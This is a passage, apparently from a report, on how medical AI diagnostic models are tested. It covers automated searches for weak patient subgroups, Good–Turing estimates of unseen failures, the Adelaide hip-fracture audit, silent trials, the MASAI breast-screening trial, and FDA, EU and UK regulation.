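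To evaluate Domino, the researchers created 1,235 test situations with a known weak group, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the weak group in 36% of the situations, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. When the weakness in everyday photographs came from a misleading correlation, a much simpler method that sorted cases by their correct label and the model's answer did better than Domino's clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give users a false sense of security.

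A later method, *LADDER* (2024), makes more use of language and reports a 50% improvement over earlier methods on medical images, measured by how many of the ten highest-ranked cases in a discovered group actually belonged to the weak group. Automatic searches can also help explain known differences in performance. Olesen et al. (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, argue that a model's use of chest drains as a shortcut can explain why it performs differently for men and women.

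The choice of network in the first step affects which groups the search finds. In their 2026 study of enlarged hearts, Bissoto and colleagues tried a general-purpose network and one trained on medical data. The performance gaps were similar, but the groups differed. Four of the 15 groups found with the medical network were linked to lung disease, compared with none of those found with the general-purpose network. A team that runs only one search should expect to miss some weak groups.

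It can also be hard to say what the patients in a discovered group share, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) objects that such groups may be "clinically opaque". Bissoto and colleagues had two groups with similar recorded characteristics, but the model found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. They argue that a hospital can still use such a group by sending its patients' X-rays to a specialist. Their version of the method makes this possible by assigning new patients to groups without needing a diagnosis.

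### Do people draw the right conclusions?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs that automatic searches had found and on which a model had done badly. The students described the kind of photograph that seemed to cause the trouble, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then tested the model on new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's average for that object.

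| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another search method | 49% |
| A random selection of errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for just a quarter of the groups the search methods found.

A clear pattern did not guarantee a correct description. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two search methods. One likely reason is that these methods look for errors, so they may collect the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. The pacemaker example earlier in this section has the same problem.

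Radiologists examining X-rays might do better than students examining photographs because they know which differences matter, or worse because differences between X-rays are often subtle. Either way, a description based on a group of errors is only a hypothesis.

### Confirming a suspected failure on new cases

Exploration means searching the results for anything unusual, and confirmation means testing one specific suspicion on cases that played no part in the search. Researchers need both because searching many groups can produce false findings by chance.

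Suppose a model misses 5% of diseased patients overall but four of the 20 in one group, an apparent miss rate of 20%. To check, a reviewer collects 100 new cases of the disease from that group and decides in advance that 11 or more misses will confirm the problem. If the group's true miss rate is 5%, the chance of a false confirmation is about 1%. If it is 20%, the test will detect the problem more than 99% of the time. The reviewer must define the group before looking at the new results, because otherwise they could adjust the definition until the miss rate looks high.

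Bissoto and colleagues followed part of this approach. They formed their groups on one set of X-rays, measured the model's performance on another, and corrected for the number of comparisons. In an earlier version of the work, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the search found a group of 738 images that analysis by recorded characteristics had missed. A model was right on only 5% of them.

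Confirmation also answers the objection that hand-picked cases are just anecdotes. If a radiologist finds three missed tumours behind the heart, the team knows to measure how often the model misses tumours there. It would be wrong to quote a failure rate from the three cases themselves, because they were chosen for being difficult. If confirmation would take months because such cases are rare, a hospital may reasonably restrict the model first, especially when a mistake could be fatal.

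### Fixing a failure can use up the test

Once developers know which cases a model fails on, they can train it to pass them. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a new bone-age model with an average error of 5.6 months under stress testing, compared with the 6.8 months published for the competition winner. However, the developers used the same set of image alterations in training and in the test, so the result is good evidence that the model can handle those alterations but weak evidence that it can handle others.

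Fixing known failures is still worthwhile, since patients benefit if a model stops making a dangerous mistake. But developers need different evidence to show that the repair works more widely. They can hold back some cases of the confirmed failure and some types of alteration from retraining, then test the model on them afterward. They should also repeat the older tests, because retraining can create new weaknesses.

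Bissoto and colleagues retrained their model to do better on one of its weak groups because that group contained many patients with pacemakers. They kept the final test separate by not using any pacemaker labels until then. In that test, the average of sensitivity and specificity on 200 X-rays rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few X-rays, the gain may be due to chance.

Each round of repairs leaves fewer unseen cases for testing. If a rare failure has only 40 known cases and the developers use 20 for retraining, the other 20 can support one fair test. Once the developers have seen the results and changed the model again, they need cases from new patients for another fair test.

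### How much testing is enough?

Testers can never prove that they have found every failure mode, but they can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often the undiscovered ones will occur. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

A team runs the model on n random cases from the clinic, confirms which outputs are wrong and sorts the errors into failure modes. If f₁ is the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once, then:

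chance that the next case shows an unseen failure mode ≈ f₁ / n

If six failure modes each appear exactly once in 2,000 consecutive test cases, the chance that the next case fails in a way not seen in the test is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. A department that scans 50,000 patients a year should therefore expect about 150 such failures a year.

This works because one of the 2,000 cases, picked at random and set aside, can be treated as the next patient. It shows a new failure mode only if that failure mode appears in none of the other 1,999 cases. This is true of exactly six cases, assuming no case shows two of the failure modes that appear in only one case.

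The algebra gives almost the same answer. Let pᵢ be the chance that a case shows failure mode i. The mode is still unseen after n cases with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance of meeting an unseen mode next is:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of failure modes seen exactly once is:

Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing this by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs from the first sum only in having n − 1 instead of n.

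The estimate is rough when f₁ is small. With a count of six, the true chance could easily be half or twice the estimate. The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the errors. For example, they might list "missed fracture beside a metal plate" and "missed fracture beside a screw" as separate failure modes that each appear once. Combining them into "missed fracture beside metal" gives one failure mode that appears twice, so f₁ drops from six to four.

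Some failures may remain undiscovered even when the estimate is zero. The team can check by testing another 2,000 random cases. If none shows a failure outside the existing list, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15% for the rate of unlisted failures.

The Good–Turing estimate requires random cases from the clinic, which a silent trial can supply but targeted tests cannot. If radiologists submit 200 difficult cases and find 20 failure modes once each, the estimate is 10%. That is the chance that the next difficult case they choose will reveal a new failure mode, not the chance that the next patient will. Consecutive patients are not a perfect random sample either, because those seen in a single winter month may have different illnesses from those seen in July.

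The estimate also doesn't account for severity. An unseen failure with a 0.3% chance of occurring could be a harmless false alarm or a missed brain bleed. For severe failures, a team needs another standard, such as testing every dangerous item on the FMEA list with cases collected for that purpose.

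## The audit of a hip-fracture detector that outperformed radiologists

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied most of these methods to a hip-fracture detector. They compared it with doctors, tested it on images from a second hospital, checked its results for groups chosen in advance and reviewed its errors. They knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system. The model did better than every doctor in the study, but the later tests found problems that could harm patients.

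### The model and its intended use

Doctors usually look for a hip fracture on a pelvic X-ray. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected fracture do not get a diagnosis from the first X-ray and need more imaging, which finds a fracture in only about a third of them. The researchers hoped that a more accurate reading of the first X-ray would get patients to surgery sooner and spare others a needless scan.

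The researchers used pelvic X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia from 2005 to 2015 and split each into separate images of the left and right hips. They trained the model on 45,786 hips, 11% of which were fractured. None of the test patients appeared in the training data.

The researchers excluded hips with metal implants because fractures look different after surgery. This removed 18,981 of 69,344 hips (27%), so the test results do not apply to hips with implants. The software can detect implants and give no reading for those hips, which is much safer than giving an unreliable one. Other developers have included patients with implants. AuntMinnie's *AI detects hip fractures on x-rays* describes a model from Singapore that can find fractures in these patients.

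The reference standard was unusually strong. It combined X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures in the main test set, so few of the positive labels depended on someone's reading of the X-ray the detector was given.

### The comparison with radiologists

For the reader study, the researchers randomly chose 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from the main test set. Thirteen doctors read the images, knowing only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. The main comparison was with five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, who used diagnostic-quality monitors.

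Each doctor's answers gave one sensitivity and one specificity, not a full curve. To calculate an AUC for each group of doctors, the researchers fitted a curve to these results. Averaging the results would have understated the doctors' skill. Suppose one doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and another has 99% and 80%. The averages are both 89.5%. But if the two are equally skilled and differ only in how willing they are to report a fracture, an equally skilled doctor whose willingness is halfway between theirs would reach about 94% on both measures (assuming bell-shaped score distributions).

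| Reader | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.994 |
| Five radiologists, diagnostic monitors | 0.969 |
| Three radiologists, ordinary monitors | 0.943 |
| Five other doctors, ordinary monitors | 0.902 |

At its chosen threshold of 0.62, the model found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. No doctor found more than 189 fractures or raised fewer than five false alarms.

The size of the model's lead depends on how the researchers scored the doctors. Doctors could report a definite fracture, a probable fracture, probably no fracture, or no fracture, and the two uncertain answers meant that the patient needed another scan. The researchers counted only a definite fracture as positive. When they also counted a probable fracture, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (95% confidence interval 0.958 to 1.000), and that interval includes the model's score.

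The stricter rule was reasonable, since a patient with a probable fracture still has to wait for another scan. But a doctor who orders that scan has not missed the fracture. The study is therefore strong evidence that the model can match radiologists at reading these X-rays, and weaker evidence that it would catch fractures they would miss.

The model's AUC was again 0.994 on all 4,577 hips in the main test set, of which 14% were fractured, so the even split between fractured and unfractured hips had not inflated its score. Its sensitivity on the main test set was 94.5% and its specificity was 99.1%.

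### External validation at Stanford

The researchers then tested the model on hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. They randomly selected 146 and excluded 65 that had metal implants, which left 40 with fractures and 41 without. They did not retrain the model or change its threshold, which they had set on the development data to match the best doctor's sensitivity of about 95%.

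| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

The AUC did not differ significantly from the one in Adelaide, and according to the abstract, the model "maintained performance on external validation". But at the fixed threshold the model missed 10 of 40 fractures, which according to the discussion would make it "clinically unusable in the new environment".

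Because the Stanford data included only 40 fractures, the true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. That whole range is below the Adelaide interval, which starts at 92%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 recovered the lost sensitivity. If the scores were true probabilities, this would mean reporting a fracture whenever its chance was at least 1 in 10,000. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so it might perform worse on new patients. It also produced five false alarms among 41 healthy hips, compared with one among 200 in Adelaide, so the change did not fully restore the model's performance.

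*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) includes an earlier version of the article, in which the researchers say they have no reasonable explanation for the shift. They had expected sensitivity and specificity to stay fairly stable if the AUC did. They were mistaken, because a general fall in scores can leave the AUC unchanged.

The reason the scores fell is still unclear. One possible cause is that the Adelaide hips were cropped from X-rays of the whole pelvis, while the Stanford images seem to have been separate X-rays of one hip. Different machines or image processing could also be responsible. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

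### Groups chosen in advance

Before looking at the errors, a radiologist listed the clinically important types of fracture and labelled them in the reader-study images. The researchers calculated an AUC for each type and for groups defined by sex and age. They had no data on race or ethnicity.

| Group | Cases | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
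| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mildly displaced fractures | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderately displaced fractures | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Fractures through the neck of the bone | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |

(In a displaced fracture, the broken parts have moved out of line.)

The researchers found "no obviously aberrant model behaviour". The model did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. Subtle fractures were the only group in which the radiologists outperformed the model, and nine cases are too few to establish a difference. However, the 2020 study of hidden stratification also found lower sensitivity for subtle fractures in what appears to be the same model.

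These figures are less reassuring than they look. The radiologists' AUC was lower for severely displaced fractures than for subtle ones, which is hard to believe because severe displacement is much easier to see. Fitting a curve to five doctors' results may be too imprecise for groups this small. The researchers also compared only AUCs here, so the table could not show whether the threshold was badly placed for a particular group.

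### Reviewing the ten errors

A radiologist then looked at all ten of the model's errors in the reader study, nine missed fractures and one false alarm. She noticed that several of these hips had abnormal bones or joints, so she labelled every such case in all 400 images and found six. Some had Paget's disease, in which abnormal bone renewal leaves bones misshapen, and others had a severely deformed femoral head, the ball at the top of the thigh bone.

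The model was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all 400 hips. An image in Liu and colleagues' paper shows that two of the errors were missed fractures and the third was the model's only false alarm in the reader study.

Another missed fracture surprised the radiologist because it was plainly displaced. The model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, and this fracture presumably belonged to one of those groups. If so, the model must have scored it higher than almost every healthy hip but still below the 0.62 threshold. The subgroup table would then show a perfect AUC for a group in which the model had missed an obvious fracture.

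Saliency maps suggested a possible cause. They often highlighted the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that doctors check for breaks. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when it was clearly broken. In the missed case, the displaced pieces lined up so that the inner curve looked intact, which may explain the error. The researchers warn against concluding much from one error. To test the idea, they could collect other displaced fractures with an apparently intact inner curve and see whether the model misses those too.

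The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* quotes Oakden-Rayner as saying these risks "were only detected via audit". That is fair for the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, since the planned groups did not include bone disease and the AUCs did not reveal the missed fracture. But an external test at a fixed threshold was enough to find the threshold problem.

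### How reliable is a pattern in six cases?

Three errors in six cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%, so the true error rate for patients with abnormal bones could be as low as about one in eight or well over half.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, the probability of three or more landing in a particular group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. The radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors, so a coincidence is more likely than that. But even if she had considered 100 groups of six, the chance of at least one containing three or more errors would be only about 2%.

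Her definition of the group is a bigger concern. It combines Paget's disease with severe deformities of the femoral head, which are different problems, and the model might fail on only one of them. Defining a group with known errors in mind also tends to exaggerate its error rate.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that readers could reasonably doubt the statistical reliability of these findings. They reply that the audit was meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to prove a statistically robust effect. This is a good defence of error review as a way to find problems, but it does not justify telling a hospital that the model is wrong about half of all patients with Paget's disease.

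The researchers could have checked the pattern without collecting new X-rays, but the article does not report such a check. They had already run the model on another 4,177 hips with known diagnoses in the main test set. If abnormal bones were as common there as in the reader study, a radiologist would have found about 60 more cases. Thirty errors among 60 would narrow the interval to between 37% and 63%.

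### Proposed safeguards

To fix the Stanford problem, the researchers propose choosing a new threshold at each hospital, which would take a lot of local data. Estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within about 3 percentage points requires some 200 confirmed fractures. If 14% of its hips were fractured, as in Adelaide, a hospital would need about 1,400 labelled hips. It would also have to repeat at least some of this work if new equipment shifted the scores again.

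Liu and colleagues report that the audit recommended further monitoring of false alarms in deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed a failure mode, the developers could change the intended use to exclude those hips, though staff could exclude a severe deformity more easily than undiagnosed Paget's disease. Monitoring should also cover missed fractures, which made up two of the three errors in abnormal bones and are more dangerous than false alarms.

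How urgent this is depends on the true error rate. The audit's FMEA rated severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. An occurrence rating of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant no more than once in six months. The Adelaide collection contained about 4,600 hips without implants per year. If 1.5% had abnormal bones, as in the reader study, an error rate of 12% would mean about 8 errors a year, or one every six or seven weeks. A rate of 88% would mean about 60 a year, or more than one a week.

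The audit also recommended detailed discussions with clinical teams about how the model would affect patient care. In the planned pathway, a positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team, with further imaging if necessary. A false positive could lead to an unnecessary admission, and a missed fracture could delay surgery, so the teams would need to agree who checks the model's output and when.

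### The planned trial

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote that they planned to test the model next in a randomised controlled trial. As of December 2026, no results from such a trial appear to have been published, and no follow-up appears to have confirmed the problem with abnormal bones. It is therefore unknown whether the model would speed up surgery or doctors would catch its mistakes.

A trial of a different product may provide some evidence about fracture detectors in general. In *UK's first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (2025), Oxford University Hospitals announced a study of RBfracture, made by the Danish company Radiobotics, at four groups of English hospitals. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department*, lists Radiobotics as the funder and December 2026 as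 the expected end date. Even a favourable result would not show that the Adelaide model is safe, because the two products may fail on different patients.

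## Trial runs in the clinic and the evidence regulators ask for

After an audit like the one in Adelaide, a hospital can run the model on its own patients. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, clinicians do not see the output, so the model's mistakes cannot affect anyone's care.

### How a silent trial works

1. Technicians connect the model to the hospital's live data, through the same network and software it would use in service.
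2. The model scores each eligible patient on arrival, and the software stores the scores where the patient's doctors cannot see them.
3. Doctors diagnose and treat everyone as usual. Weeks or months later, researchers compare the diagnoses with the stored scores.
4. The team adjusts the threshold to suit local patients and equipment.
5. The team tests the new threshold on further patients, compares the results with criteria it set before the trial, and decides whether doctors should start seeing the output.

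For a model that flags collapsed lungs, a hospital might require that 99% of X-rays receive a score within five minutes, that the model flags no more than 10% of X-rays, and that the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 90%. Finding 143 of 150 collapsed lungs would just meet the last criterion, with an interval of 90.7% to 97.7%. If 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, the trial would need about 15,000 patients to include 150 with the condition.

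The hospital also has to decide what to do if the model flags a collapsed lung that the doctor has missed. Someone who reads the stored scores that day could help the patient, but the trial would no longer be completely silent. One option is for a second radiologist to check urgent flags and record every time they step in.

### Kidney scans in the wrong file format

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The condition often goes away by itself, but some children need surgery. The model predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need it.

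| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after converting the files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model predicted surgery for every kidney. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the affected kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

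The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the live ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the live images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84. They could not have found this problem with the random test set, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

The researchers had adapted the system to the patients in the first trial, so they ran a second trial on new patients. The AUC held up, but the threshold was still badly placed. They had set it to find 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. The system found 99% of them, but it also raised false alarms for 48% of the kidneys that did not. A higher threshold would probably have avoided some of those false alarms and still met the target.

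Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every group of patients they could measure, and take this as evidence that the model is safe. But the second trial included only six observations of girls' kidneys that needed surgery. Even if the model classified all six correctly, its true miss rate for such kidneys could plausibly be 39%.

### Choosing local settings in Manchester

A silent trial can also show how much work a model would create. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise's chest X-ray program silently at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Each hospital must choose which of the program's 124 findings should move an X-ray up the reading queue.

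The researchers had 13,802 X-rays from the silent trial, all requested by family doctors, but had not followed the patients long enough to know who had cancer, so they estimated sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer.

| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers prioritised | New X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

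Clinicians chose the list of 32. If 1% of patients have a visible cancer, as the researchers assumed, using the list of 41 would move roughly 1,200 extra X-rays up the queue for each additional cancer prioritised. If too many X-rays are prioritised, patients with cancer still have to wait.

The earlier patients were only those whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality. That makes sense for a tool that reorders a queue, but the 95.9% does not show how often the program would find a cancer that a radiologist had missed. Employees of the program's developer and of the company whose platform ran it co-wrote the paper.

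### What a silent trial can miss

Silent trials are good at exposing technical faults and changes in the mix of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using them to measure missing data, delays, and how often a model receives patients it was not designed for. In Kelly and colleagues' silent trial in London, a breast-screening AI would have recalled far too many women.

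Researchers can only compare the model's scores with diagnoses that someone eventually made. Suppose 1,000 patients in a trial have cancer, and doctors diagnose 900 of them before the trial ends. The model flags 855 of those 900 and 50 of the other 100. Researchers would calculate its sensitivity as 95% (855 of 900), although it flagged only 90.5% of the patients who had cancer (905 of 1,000).

| | In reality | In the trial's records |
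|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 1,000 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 905 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 95.0% |

In the trial, the 50 cancers that only the model found count as false alarms, and the 50 that everyone missed count as correct negatives. The trial therefore overstates the model's sensitivity and does not credit the model with detecting cancer in the patients it could have helped most. Longer follow-up reduces the problem, as does a second expert reading of a random sample of X-rays that neither the doctor nor the model considered abnormal.

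A silent trial also cannot measure how clinicians respond to the output, because they never see it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly show whether a tool saves pathologists time.

Silent trials also vary in quality. Researchers who reviewed published silent trials say that some used measures with no clinical value and that no formal guidelines exist (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). One of them, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads a project to write guidance for them.

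### Estimating the harm from missed infections

Even an accurate count of a model's misses does not show how much they would harm patients. In *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate this harm from old records, but they have not yet published any results.

The tool predicts whether a blood culture, a laboratory test for microbes in the blood, will be positive. If the predicted chance is below 5%, it advises emergency doctors not to take one. This saves tests but could leave a dangerous infection undetected.

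The researchers plan to run the tool on records from a Dutch hospital from 2018 to mid-2023, for which the culture results are already known. They will select every positive culture that the tool would have advised against, then remove contaminated samples and patients for whom doctors would not use the tool, such as those with a suspected heart-valve infection.

Two reviewers will then read each remaining case and answer nine questions about what could have happened without the culture. Three questions are about antibiotics, one is about unnecessary tests, three are about hospital admission and the patient's outcome, and two are about overall harm and cost. If the reviewers give opposite answers to more than two questions about a case, two independent specialists will resolve the disagreement.

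The method takes little time because reviewers have few cases to read. About 11% of cultures are positive and the tool has missed fewer than 5% of those in earlier tests, so reviewers would expect at most 55 cases per 10,000 cultures. They can also judge how serious each miss is, which sensitivity does not measure.

The main weakness is that reviewers have to imagine what would have happened without a culture, when the real patients had one and their doctors could act on the result. Schinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might judge the same cases differently and that repeated misses of a rare condition could go unnoticed. One of the two reviewers, Schinkel, also helped develop the tool, so outside reviewers would make the findings more convincing.

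The researchers intend the results to help decide whether to use the tool, but the protocol sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable. Setting one in advance would make it harder to explain away a bad result. A separate randomised trial of the same tool will measure what happens when doctors follow its advice.

### Supervised roll-out

If the silent results are good, a hospital can start showing the model's outputs to a small group of clinicians, who review each one and decide whether to use it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop". The hospital records how often clinicians accept or overrule the model and what happens next. In a later arrangement, "human-on-the-loop", the software acts and staff check some of its actions afterwards.

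Close supervision lets staff catch errors while the hospital learns how people use the tool. In Thailand, for example, specialists checked every image that Google's eye-screening system assessed. But clinicians may be unusually careful in the first weeks. The MHRA, the UK regulator, warns in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that users may scrutinise a device less as they get used to its being right. A hospital should therefore measure again, after several months, how many errors clinicians catch.

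A supervised roll-out also has no fair comparison group. If doctors find more cancers after they start using the tool, the cause could be the tool, a new scanner or sicker patients.

### Randomised trials

In a large randomised trial, the groups should be similar in every respect except their use of the tool, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the tool. Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole hospitals. The trial also measures the combined effect of the model and its users, including any automation bias.

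In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 published trials and found that 81% reported a positive result on their main measure. The share of diagnostic products that work may be lower, because companies and researchers are more likely to run trials of promising tools, and journals may be more likely to publish successes.

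### The MASAI breast-screening trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is one of the strongest cases for diagnostic AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI program, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, using the AI's marks as an aid.

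Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main result. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. (For women who have had their last screening, the count covers the following two years.)

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
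|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support was non-inferior to standard screening, meaning that its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher, a margin set in advance. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support was non-inferior. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

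According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. US hospitals got much worse results from early computer-aided mammography.

The sensitivity figure should be read with some caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused any trouble. Others may be cancers that would have appeared years later, and finding those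 early could save lives. Later screening rounds should help show which explanation is right.

MASAI does not show whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer. It also tested one product in one country's screening programme, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. The result therefore does not support letting AI clear mammograms alone, and it may not apply in the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. In Blum and colleagues' Swiss results, another program missed far more cancers on one make of machine, which is a good reason for each hospital to run its own silent trial even after a successful randomised one.

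### What the FDA asks for

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most diagnostic software before a company can sell it. A common route is the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older product need not use AI, but the new one must, among other conditions, have the same intended use and not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

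The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the agency's draft advice on what companies should submit. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will not be binding either.

Several of the recommendations address weaknesses of test scores:

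- Companies should show that test data are independent of training data, for example because they come from completely different clinical sites, and that developers had no access to them.
- They should explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians provided the labels, the company should report how many took part, their qualifications and how much they disagreed.
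- The test data should represent the intended patients and look like the data the product will receive in use.
- Companies should look for confounders, such as a ruler that appears only in photographs of melanomas. The FDA warns that these are particularly hard to identify if the test data contain them too.
- The risk assessment should cover users who misunderstand the output, including those who do not know that performance differs between subtypes of a disease.

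A company that followed this advice would have a good chance of finding the chest-drain shortcut. But a good external test and a careful risk file do not show what doctors will do with the output.

### European rules

The EU regulates diagnostic software under its medical device laws, which require manufacturers to provide clinical evidence. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body must assess them under the device laws.

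The high-risk rules for these devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed the date by a year in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. Following such standards is voluntary, but the law presumes that a company that follows them meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

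Manufacturers object to following two sets of rules. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry group, had asked lawmakers to put the AI requirements into device law instead. The new regulation allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, which would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act for products regulated mainly under their own laws.

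### The UK's AI Airlock

In the UK, AI with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which lawmakers wrote with more static products in mind. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock to find out where those rules fit AI badly. In the Airlock, companies and officials work through regulatory problems using real products. The second phase ended in 2026 and included seven products chosen from 51 applications.

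The MHRA concluded that controlled testing does not adequately reproduce performance in use, so manufacturers should plan monitoring from the start. It also found that a statistically significant change in performance is not always clinically important. With enough patients, a drop in sensitivity from 95.0% to 94.8% could be statistically significant, while a small hospital might have too few patients to confirm a drop to 85%.

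Hospitals and developers can learn from these conclusions but do not have to follow them.

| | Binding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US | Device law, including FDA authorisation and reports of deaths and serious injuries | The FDA's draft guidance |
| EU | Device laws now, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices from August 2028 | Technical standards |
| UK | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | The AI Airlock report |

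### How many products have had a trial?

Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that followed patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

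The other devices may still have been tested. Companies may have submitted accuracy studies to the FDA, and a search can miss a trial whose registration does not name the product. Some devices do jobs, such as sharpening an image, for which a trial measuring deaths would make little sense. But even if the search missed nine out of ten evaluations of patient outcomes, about 98% of the devices would have had none.

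Evidence about accuracy is more common but often comes from the manufacturer. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Seven (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the studies of the other 29 were independent of the manufacturer.

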